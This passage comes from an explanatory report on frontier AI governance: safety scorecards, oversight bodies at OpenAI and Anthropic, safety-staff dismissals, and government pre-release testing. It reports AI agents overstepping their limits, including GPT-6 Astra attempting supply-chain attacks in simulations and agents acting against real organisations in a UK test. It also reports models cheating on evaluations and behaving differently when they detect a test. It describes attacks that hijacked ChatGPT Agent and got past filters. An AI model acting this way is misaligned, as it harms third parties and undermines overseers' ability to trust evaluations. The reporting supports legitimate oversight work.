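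The scorecards conflict most clearly on IBM. It had the highest transparency score ever, but in the White House study it got no points for red-teaming or weight security. Both results can be right, because most of the transparency indicators cover subjects like training data, energy use and customers, and a company can be very open about these without having tested whether its model could help someone make a weapon. IBM mainly sells to businesses, which may want this information before they buy.

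OpenAI's results conflict for a similar reason. It came first in the White House study, but in the 2025 Transparency Index it ranked second from last among the six companies that have appeared in every edition. It got no points there for basic information about its model, such as size and architecture. Keeping this information secret may harm research and competition, but it matters much less for severe risks than whether the company tested its safeguards.

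The scorecards also treat missing evidence differently. Wang and colleagues gave zeros for weight security when they found no evidence, while the Future of Life Institute decided it couldn't assess weight security and left it out. The zeros may be unfair to companies with good security, but leaving the subject out means that poor security doesn't lower a company's score.

### Have scorecards changed what companies do?

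The best evidence that scorecards have changed what companies do comes from the 2024 edition of the Transparency Index. After low scores the year before, the researchers asked companies to submit reports and discussed them with company staff for months. On average, companies published new information on 16.6 of the 100 indicators, and every company scored in both years published something new. Some also set up internal processes for disclosure. The index probably caused these changes, since the companies disclosed the information in reports written for it.

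But these were changes in disclosure, and they didn't all last. By 2025 most of the companies had refused to submit a report. A bad score does a company little harm if its customers don't care about it, and taking part uses staff time.

Evidence of safer conduct is much weaker. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions, but he gave no example of a decision it had changed. He also cited the number of companies answering the survey, which was five of nine in 2026. This suggests that some companies care about their grades. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reported that five companies took part for the first time in the winter edition. Still, all four companies that the panel criticised over their pause pledges answered the survey in 2026, so a company can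 cooperate with a scorecard while weakening the promises it grades.

Scorecards may have more influence through governments, because a company can't ignore a regulator's questions as easily as a researcher's. According to Wan and colleagues, the first Transparency Index contributed to the transparency requirements in the EU's AI Act.

Scorecards based on public documents may also become less informative as companies share more with governments. The Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly focus on private disclosure, while public reporting on the effects of AI models remains uneven. If a company stops publishing its test results and gives them to a government agency instead, its score will fall even though the agency may now be checking its claims more carefully.

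## Boards, safety teams and staff inside the companies

When the safety team thinks a model isn't ready but managers want to launch it, the decision at OpenAI normally belongs to the chief executive or someone the chief executive has chosen. At Anthropic, the chief executive and one other officer normally decide together. The public documents that the scorecards are based on describe these arrangements fairly well but give much less detail about what happens when people disagree.

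### OpenAI's advisers, committee and foundation

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is an internal panel that reviews a model's test results and safeguards and recommends what to do. Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, the company's leadership appoints the panel and can reject its advice. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European legal requirements, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model if the remaining risk is above an acceptable level. The panel's advice informs the written justification for accepting a risk, but the document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who approves a launch.

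The Safety and Security Committee has more power. Its members are directors of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that this committee could require safeguards or halt a release. The foundation can also appoint and remove the company's directors. At the time of the restructuring, nearly the same people sat on the foundation's board and the company's, including Sam Altman, the chief executive. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the committee has ever delayed a model, because a launch can be late for many reasons.

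The committee has less control over the rules themselves. OpenAI presents important changes to its governance framework to the committee "for oversight", which isn't the same as requiring its approval. The company has 30 days after an update to publish the changes and its reasons, so it could loosen a rule, launch a model under the new rule and explain the change four weeks later.

### Anthropic's officer, trust and founders

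Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, reviews major contracts and interprets unclear rules. The officer and the chief executive together make "the ultimate determination" about whether a risk assessment is good enough and what the company will do next. The officer can apparently block a decision by refusing to approve it, but the policy has no rule for a disagreement between the two and doesn't specify who appoints the officer or who can dismiss them. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder. A co-founder is harder to ignore than a junior compliance manager but less independent of the people running the company.

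The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust usually receive a Risk Report only after these two executives have approved it. Suppose they approve one on 1 March and send it to the board and the trust the same day. If the report needs an outside review, the reviewers must receive it within a week, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. On that schedule, their comments could arrive as late as 7 April, and Anthropic could be selling the models throughout. The company says it will try to put the outside review before the board's and the trust's, and may require this later. The trust can directly veto only reports that rely heavily on the risk from rivals' models.

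The trust has five trustees, who choose their own successors. Its rules are meant to keep them free of any financial interest in the company, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trust's main power is over the board. The trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them elect first one of the company's five directors, then two, then three, as Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains. A board with a majority chosen by the trust could replace the chief executive, which is a serious threat but a slow way to stop a launch that is only days away.

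A large enough majority of shareholders can change Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and take away its powers without the trustees' consent, according to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Anthropic's October 2026 filing for its share offering shows that the seven co-founders receive 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through a single special share, while the trust elects most of the board (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees side with them, so the employees could decide the outcome of a serious dispute between the founders and the trust.

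Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. Anthropic lists AI safety among the trustees' areas of expertise, so his view is partly a judgment about how they will use their power. The distinction matters because a competent director with no background in AI may not recognise a weak argument that a model is safe.

| Body | Who appoints it | What it sees | Can it stop a release? | Who can overrule it |
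|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's leadership | Test results and safeguards | No, it only recommends | OpenAI's leadership |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The foundation's board | Information it requests from leadership | Yes | The foundation's board, by changing the members |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its board chooses new directors | What its committee and shared directors learn | Yes, through the committee or by replacing the company's directors | No shareholder, but two state attorneys general supervise it |
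| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | The policy doesn't specify | The full risk assessment and staff feedback | Apparently, by refusing approval | The policy doesn't specify |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The existing trustees | Approved Risk Reports and regular briefings | Directly in one case, otherwise only through the directors it elects | The founders and employees together |

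OpenAI and Anthropic are also public benefit corporations, so their directors may weigh the public good against profit. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, illustrated the difference with Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter. Musk offered so much money that Twitter's directors had a duty to sell, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered other factors.

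Public benefit corporation status would protect a board that delayed a launch out of caution from shareholders who wanted it sooner, but it wouldn't make a reckless board delay. Experts told ABC News that Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said the real test would come when the public benefit became costly.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

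The other large American developers have published less about who can block a launch. In their 2025 frameworks, Google DeepMind relied on internal councils, Meta on reviews by senior managers, and xAI, now SpaceX's AI division, on employees it called risk owners. None of these frameworks gave a body outside management a veto over launches. The founders of Google, Meta and SpaceX also control most of the votes at their companies, so other shareholders can't force a change. An internal council can still persuade managers to delay a model, and may do so often, but outsiders would rarely hear about it.

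The Accord's board committees would add some oversight at all three companies, but a committee that reviews progress reports has much less power than one that can halt a release.

### Two tests of power at OpenAI

In November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit used its strongest power and dismissed Altman. It told the public only that he had not been consistently candid with the board. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

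Nobody seriously disputed the board's legal right to remove Altman. The decision failed because the board needed the staff to keep working for the company, and they refused. A law firm that reviewed the episode concluded in 2024 that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct hadn't required his removal. It also found that concerns about product safety hadn't prompted the decision. So the episode is good evidence about the limits of a board's formal power, but weaker evidence about how staff would react if a board held back a dangerous model and published its reasons.

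Employees might well support a delay. Korbak, Wang and Balesni report in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier in 2026. But signing a petition is much easier than accepting a delay that lowers the value of one's own shares.

In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to Superalignment, a new team that would work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that it had been struggling to get computing power. People familiar with the team told Fortune that it had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

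OpenAI promised the team a specific share of its computing power, but didn't publish how much it had or a schedule for handing it over. Because the promise was for 20% of the 2023 amount, the team's share of the total would also have shrunk as the company grew. If OpenAI's computing power had doubled every year (a hypothetical rate), the team's share would have been 10% after one year and 2.5% after three. Outsiders learned that the team was short of computing power only because insiders told them. If OpenAI had published the team's usage every quarter, they would have known much earlier.

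### How Anthropic has checked its own compliance

Anthropic's 2024 review of its compliance found four shortfalls. The company had run tests late, left out some test techniques, been unable to establish the safety margin from its tests, and replaced the tasks it used to test how well a model could act on its own. The old policy had listed some tasks as placeholders, and on one reading Anthropic should have amended the policy before using different ones. Anthropic considered the new tasks a better test and judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk.

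Anthropic chose the standard, examined the evidence and judged its own compliance. It concluded that the policy needed more flexibility and that the company needed to track its compliance better. Better tracking makes future breaches easier to notice, but the added flexibility removes some rules, so conduct that would have broken them no longer counts as a breach.

Anthropic now promises to commission an outside review of its compliance about once a year. The reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures, such as completing a test on time, but doesn't judge the quality of the test or of the company's decisions. Anthropic doesn't promise to publish the results. As of May 2026, its public list of policy updates included the findings of its own 2024 review but none from an outside one.

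Reviews of the risk itself are more informative. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. Sabotage could include a model inside the company hiding flaws in safety research or tampering with the training of its successor. METR reviewed an early sabotage report on Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and the report on Opus 4.6 in 2026. Both times it saw material that the public didn't. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low, but disputed parts of Anthropic's reasoning.

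METR's reviewers have publicly disagreed with Anthropic over the early warning threshold for automated research, but they depend on the company to give them the right records. If Anthropic's monitoring missed an act of sabotage, an outside reviewer would probably miss it too, even after reading every page of the report.

### The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026

Outside reviewers also depend on staff who are willing to talk to them. In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation into how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face that summer. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the incident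 independently. METR had published its report in late August.

OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers over a "breach of trust" and gave the public few details. In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said its investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Balesni said OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

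Korbak and colleagues replied in a letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They denied leaking information for a news article about OpenAI's newest models having a chain of thought that is harder to monitor. The chain of thought is the written reasoning a model produces before it answers, and staff read it for signs of bad intentions. The researchers said the leak had damaged their work, because they were trying to get several companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't follow.

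| Issue | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account | Evidence that could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rules | The policies were clear, and the three broke them several times | OpenAI was still writing policies for the investigation, and they followed the norms of the time | The written policies in force on each date |
| Korbak's contact with METR | OpenAI has not linked the dismissals to METR | The company told him orally that this was the reason | His messages to METR and any record of the meeting |
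| Balesni's work with other companies | No public details | Senior staff knew of it, and he removed sensitive details before sharing material | The material he shared and his managers' testimony |
| Wang's access to an executive's email | No public details | She had permission, had asked for the access to end, and reported opening a sensitive email within minutes | Access records and her requests to the IT department |

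Wang accepts that she opened a sensitive email meant for an executive, and Balesni accepts that he shared material outside the company, but they and OpenAI disagree about whether this was misconduct. OpenAI may have had good grounds for at least some of the dismissals if it had clear written rules. But if the rules were changing from week to week, it punished people for conduct that their managers had accepted. All the evidence that could settle this is inside OpenAI or in private messages, so outsiders have no good basis for choosing between the two accounts.

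The dismissals could make other staff more cautious whichever account is true. An engineer at OpenAI who wants to warn an outside evaluator about a gap in a test now knows that the company dismissed METR's main technical contact, but not exactly what he was dismissed for, so the safe choice is to say nothing. OpenAI could reduce this effect without discussing anyone's case by publishing rules on what staff may share with evaluators, which was one of the letter's requests.

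Clear rules would be particularly useful because Altman publicly committed OpenAI on 12 September to giving evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Korbak and colleagues, who recount this commitment, feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to retreat from it. They ended the letter with "OpenAI is nothing without its people," a slogan that OpenAI's staff had used in November 2023 to bring Altman back.

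### How staff can report a problem

Under Anthropic's safety policy, staff can report a possible breach of the policy, anonymously or by name, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer. The company promises to investigate promptly, correct any confirmed breach and protect the person who made the report from retaliation. The board receives a summary of all reports every quarter and is told promptly about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. In February 2026 Anthropic also gave staff a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

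Suppose an engineer discovers that someone switched off a biological weapons filter for a group of customers for two weeks. She reports it anonymously, and the investigators confirm it. The board must be told if the safety risk was material, but Anthropic says only that it "may" tell the public. Its next Risk Report, which could be months away, should mention the lapse if it was noteworthy. At least 200 employees receive an unredacted copy of each report, so many people could notice if Anthropic left the lapse out.

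The reporting channel has two weak points. First, a board member must be among the people who can receive complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer, but the policy has no similar rule for complaints about the chief executive. Second, the channel is for reporting breaches of the policy, which now requires less than it used to. An employee who thinks a launch is dangerous may have no breach to report if the launch received the required approvals.

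Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after Vox revealed it. Anthropic promises not to impose terms that would discourage current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. But the employer making such a promise is also the one that could retaliate, and whistleblowers most need legal protection when the employer breaks its promise.

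Some employees skip internal channels or give up on them. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving AI. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed too and said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development.

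Coxon had spent three years doing research at the two companies, so his opinion of their priorities deserves some weight. But a general warning like his can't show whether either company broke a particular promise. That would require documents or test records, which departing employees usually can't take with them.

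## What government testing before release has found and changed

Government testers run the model themselves, so they can get evidence that a departing employee can't take home. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) do most of this testing. Both need a developer's consent to test a model before its release, and neither can block the release.

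### How a voluntary test works

Suppose the company that built K, the imaginary model from earlier, has signed an agreement with CAISI, which is part of the standards agency NIST. Some weeks before launch, the company gives CAISI's staff access to K. Developers often supply a version with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. As in the company's own tests, a version that doesn't refuse requests shows the most K can do. The testers can also switch the filters back on and try to get past them, which tests the safeguards rather than K's ability.

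Specialists from other agencies can take part in the testing, and some tests run on classified systems. CAISI gives its findings to the company, which decides whether to fix a problem, postpone the launch or launch as planned. NIST describes the intended result as "voluntary product improvements" and mentions no duty to publish anything. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on models that were still unreleased. Testing is therefore routine, but the count doesn't show how often it changed a launch.

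### From the 2024 agreements to the 2026 order

The US and UK institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly. That August, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The two institutes then tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. AISI's published results are dated 19 November and 18 December 2024, about four weeks after the Claude model's launch and two weeks after o1's.

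CAISI later renegotiated these agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, and on 5 May 2026 it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. UK AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft the same day. UK AISI's work now covers more than models, and in July 2026 it described its attempts to defeat the monitoring systems that frontier developers use internally.

The American arrangements have been less stable. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as CAISI's director after four days, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In May the Commerce Department took details of the new agreements off its website without explanation. In June officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in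 Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

Members of both parties objected. In a letter, Senator Budd, a Republican, urged the White House to let CAISI publish its research, which he thought would help developers of models and tests (Senator Budd's office, 2026). Representative Khanna, a Democrat, asked the Commerce Department to justify the pause and the removal of both Burns and his successor, Chris Fall (Khanna, 2026).

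CAISI has since published some assessments, and those NIST lists include reports on GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, two models from the Chinese company Z.ai. (NIST has renamed the centre CAISSI, in line with the administration's preferred term for AI.) Anyone can download the GLM models' weights, so CAISI needs no agreement to test them and has no company secrets to protect. It's much harder to publish findings about an American model that its developer shared in confidence.

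### What the June order set up

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. He had postponed a nearly identical version in late May, after the White House had already invited AI executives, as Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Under the text that the White House published, the process works like this:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
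2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building will be covered.
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together select those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

A developer can decline to take part, because the order expressly does not authorise any mandatory licence, permit or approval before release. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that it also sets no penalty for declining, but they think a company that declines might find it harder to win government contracts or become a trusted partner.

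The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If the government received K on 1 March and the partners got it on 31 March, the company might not release it to the public until May. The rejected May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

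The order also covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help novices make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside it. CAISI could still test that model under its separate agreements.

### The unpublished framework

On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the framework by the deadline. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials reviewed the framework with a larger group of companies. They planned to give the details only to participants, sources told Axios in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

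The White House still hadn't published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The framework covers only closed models, so developers who publish their weights are exempt for now, Gao (2026) reports in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*. People expected it to mirror evaluations that were already under way, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Outsiders don't know who the trusted partners are or what happens when a model does badly.

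There is a good case for secrecy, but it applies mainly to the benchmarks and thresholds, which are classified. If developers knew the test questions, they could train their models on them, and an attacker could learn from the questions what the government is most worried about. Companies may also share more if they trust the government to protect their trade secrets. The framework itself is unclassified, as Constantin (2026) explains in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. A White House official told Axios only that being unclassified didn't mean the government would "broadcast them to everyone".

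On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish it, in a letter released by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The signatories ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress. They accepted that the government might need to withhold some parts, but wanted to see the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They argued that sharing the rules only with the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers, and that Congress needed to see the rules while working on rules of its own.

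Others made similar objections. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling", as Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The Cato Institute (2026), which generally opposes regulation, complained that outsiders wouldn't know the criteria or the reasons for any result. According to Nolan, critics also feared that the government was quietly deciding which companies would get a head start.

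The signatories' compromise seems right. The government could publish how it chooses trusted partners, how quickly it reports a flaw to the developer, and whether it checks the fix, without revealing any test questions. For now, when a company says it followed the framework, outsiders can't tell what that required.

### Flaws that companies fixed in 2025

The best evidence that government testing improves safeguards comes from 2025, when both institutes worked with OpenAI and Anthropic. CAISI tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web and uses a computer on the user's behalf. In September, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new security flaws in the product. OpenAI at first thought its other protections made the flaws harmless, but the testers combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, and the combined attack succeeded about half the time. An attacker could have taken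 over the computer the agent was using and acted as the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

UK AISI focused on safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. Anthropic gave both institutes access to prototypes of its filters. They found a general way to disguise harmful requests, and Anthropic says it then redesigned the filters to address the whole class of attacks instead of patching one example.

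The companies chose which cases to report and may have left out flaws they didn't fix. But they had little reason to invent the flaws they described, and the details are specific enough to be convincing. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent but found the flaws in the released product, so its testing shortened users' exposure but didn't prevent it.

These repairs were also easy to make. A company that can fix a vulnerability in a day, without postponing anything, will usually want to do so whether or not it has promised to. The 2025 cases are therefore weak evidence about what a company would do if a test implied a three-month delay. Systems also remained vulnerable after the repairs. In February 2026, UK AISI published an automated technique that could find general ways past even the best-defended ones.

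### Testing what models can do

UK AISI also measures how well models can hack. In spring 2026 it gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a set of 95 short cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty. GPT-5.5 passed an average of 71.4% of the expert tasks, compared with 68.6% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GPT-5.5 also completed a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network in 2 of 10 attempts.

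By December, UK AISI needed a harder test. According to its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it built a simulated corporate network called Zero Energy, had security specialists review the design, and did not deliberately leave a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The earlier GPT-6 Astra also broke into the network, Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*.

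The result doesn't show that a customer could do the same to a real company, because UK AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. It does support OpenAI's earlier conclusion, in *Path to Astra*, that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the higher of the two capability levels in the company's Preparedness Framework. Outsiders usually have to take a company's word for judgments like this, but here they also have evidence from a government test.

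### Testing what models choose to do

The result of a second UK AISI test fits less well with OpenAI's account. In the summer of 2026, several AI agents attacked outside systems when their testers had asked them only to complete a cybersecurity exercise. UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release to see whether it would do the same.

Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) describe the design in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*. They had an AI model write 100 scenarios in which Astra faced a hard hacking challenge against a specified target, earlier attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Another AI model simulated everything outside Astra, so nothing real was at risk. They ran each scenario five times, for up to 200 turns per run, with OpenAI's cyber filters off.

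UK AISI was looking for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that the target uses. GPT-6 Astra reached the most severe stage, where it tried to get such code into an outside project, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which was tested on a smaller set of scenarios (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). Some of Astra's other runs stopped after an earlier unauthorised step, such as creating a fake identity, so 29.2% understates how often it went outside its task.

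But the percentages don't estimate how often Astra would behave like this in ordinary use, because the researchers had asked for scenarios likely to provoke it. Part of the gap between the models may also come from differences in skill, because a model that gets stuck on the early steps never reaches the last one, even if it would have taken that step.

For the ten scenarios that had provoked the most attacks in early testing, the researchers also tried instructions with one extra line, which told the model that any target not on the list was off limits. Attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49, so a careful user could prevent most, but not all, of this behaviour with one sentence.

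On the same ten scenarios, without the added line, Astra asked for permission to do something specific in 82% of runs. It always got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as permission, sometimes after noting that no human had written the reply. The older models never asked. Asking is a good habit in an agent, but it provides little protection if the agent treats any reply as permission.

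By contrast, OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra broke safety and security rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol across OpenAI's alignment tests as a whole. The system card also describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The UK AISI and OpenAI results can both be right, because a model may stay within its limits more often in everyday programming and still break them more often when it is stuck on a hacking problem. Outside tests are therefore worth having even when a company tests honestly, since UK AISI chose a situation that would barely affect an average over ordinary tasks.

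### What changed after the findings

The table includes two government interventions from June 2026 that may or may not have followed from formal tests.

| Model | Finding or concern | Change to the model or safeguards | Change to the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 (2024) | Joint US-UK results, published after launch | None visible | None visible |
| ChatGPT Agent (2025) | Two security flaws | Fixed within one business day | None, as it was already on sale |
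| Anthropic's filters (2025) | A general way to disguise harmful requests | Redesigned | None visible |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Officials feared that users could get around Fable's safeguards | Anthropic strengthened security | Off the market until it had done so |
| GPT-5.6 (June 2026) | Not public | Not public | At first only for partners approved by officials |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Supply-chain attacks in simulations | None visible | None visible |
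| GPT-6.2 Astra (December 2026) | Beat Zero Energy in 12 of 12 attempts | None visible | None, as it was already on sale |

The large changes to releases all came in June. Less than two weeks after Trump signed an order that ruled out licensing, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two best models. A reporter interviewed in PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* said this was the first known case of the government effectively telling a leading AI company that its models weren't safe for the public. Later that month, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, then released the model publicly on 9 July.

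Jessica Ji, an analyst at the research centre CSET, told Gao that the American programme is voluntary only in name, because a company cannot refuse once the White House sees a national security risk. Transformer argues almost the opposite, that American vetting has little influence on outcomes. Both views can be true, because CAISI cannot itself hold a model back, but other parts of the government can find the power to do so and may use it with or without a test result. Five Democratic senators asked the White House to explain its standards for evaluating models and its reasons for restricting Anthropic's. Without published findings, outsiders can't tell whether a careful evaluation led to the June decisions.

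OpenAI's lack of a visible response to the Astra simulations is easier to defend. Souly and colleagues thought that OpenAI's filters would probably have blocked much of the behaviour, so OpenAI could reasonably launch the model with the filters on. It may also have made changes that it didn't announce. But people sometimes run these models without filters, most obviously when testing how well the models can hack.

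### What a test can miss

In July 2026, UK AISI discovered that agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people and organisations. It had run the test 122 times and found 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with its cyber filters disabled, took the other two. The testers had given the agents live internet access to make conditions closer to those of a human attacker. According to OpenAI, the testers hadn't told the agents how they could and couldn't use that access.

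Simulating the internet, as UK AISI did for Astra, avoids that danger but makes it easier for a model to notice that it is being tested. Souly and colleagues consider this the main limitation of their results. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual to pass, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt. The researchers believe this second effect may explain some of Astra's attacks. In April 2026 UK AISI reported that an agent inside one of its closed test environments had identified the institute by name, despite efforts to prevent this.

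Models also cheat on tests, for instance by searching for the answers online. UK AISI found attempts to cheat in all of its cyber evaluations, at rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. If the testers don't notice, they may credit a model with abilities it doesn't have.

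Short tests tend to err in the other direction, making a model look less dangerous than it is. UK AISI found that models can solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computing power, so a limited computing budget can hide some of what a model can do. Thirty days is enough to find many flaws, but attackers will have far more time after the launch. A company could also give the government an early version of a model and keep training it during those 30 days. The testers' findings would then apply to a version that the company never releases.

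## Contracts, donations and pressure between governments and AI companies

The US government tests frontier models, buys them, and relies on their developers for warnings about new dangers. It can also cut a developer off from customers. Some of the developers' executives give money to politicians. These ties can improve the government's oversight or make it less independent.

| Relation | How it could improve safety | How it could weaken safety |
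|---|---|---|
| Customer | Officials can write tests and security requirements into contracts | They can demand that a company drop a limit, or overlook faults in a product they depend on |
| Political ally | A company can win support for rules that bind its rivals too | Officials may go easy on supporters and be hard on opponents |
| Security partner | Officials get early warnings and learn from specialists | Both sides may hide problems from the public |
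| Coercive power | Officials can stop a dangerous release | They can punish a company for keeping a safeguard |

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could identify a target and launch a strike by itself.

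In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to accept the language. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered Claude's removal within 180 days, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts.

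A supply-chain-risk designation lets the government exclude a product from its own systems and from its contractors' work on them. Officials typically apply the label to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments (Croxton, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, 2026). Anthropic's lawyer argued that the Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude instead (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026).

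The designation cost Anthropic much more than one lost customer would have. The company gave the court evidence that cancellations could cost it hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* later advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

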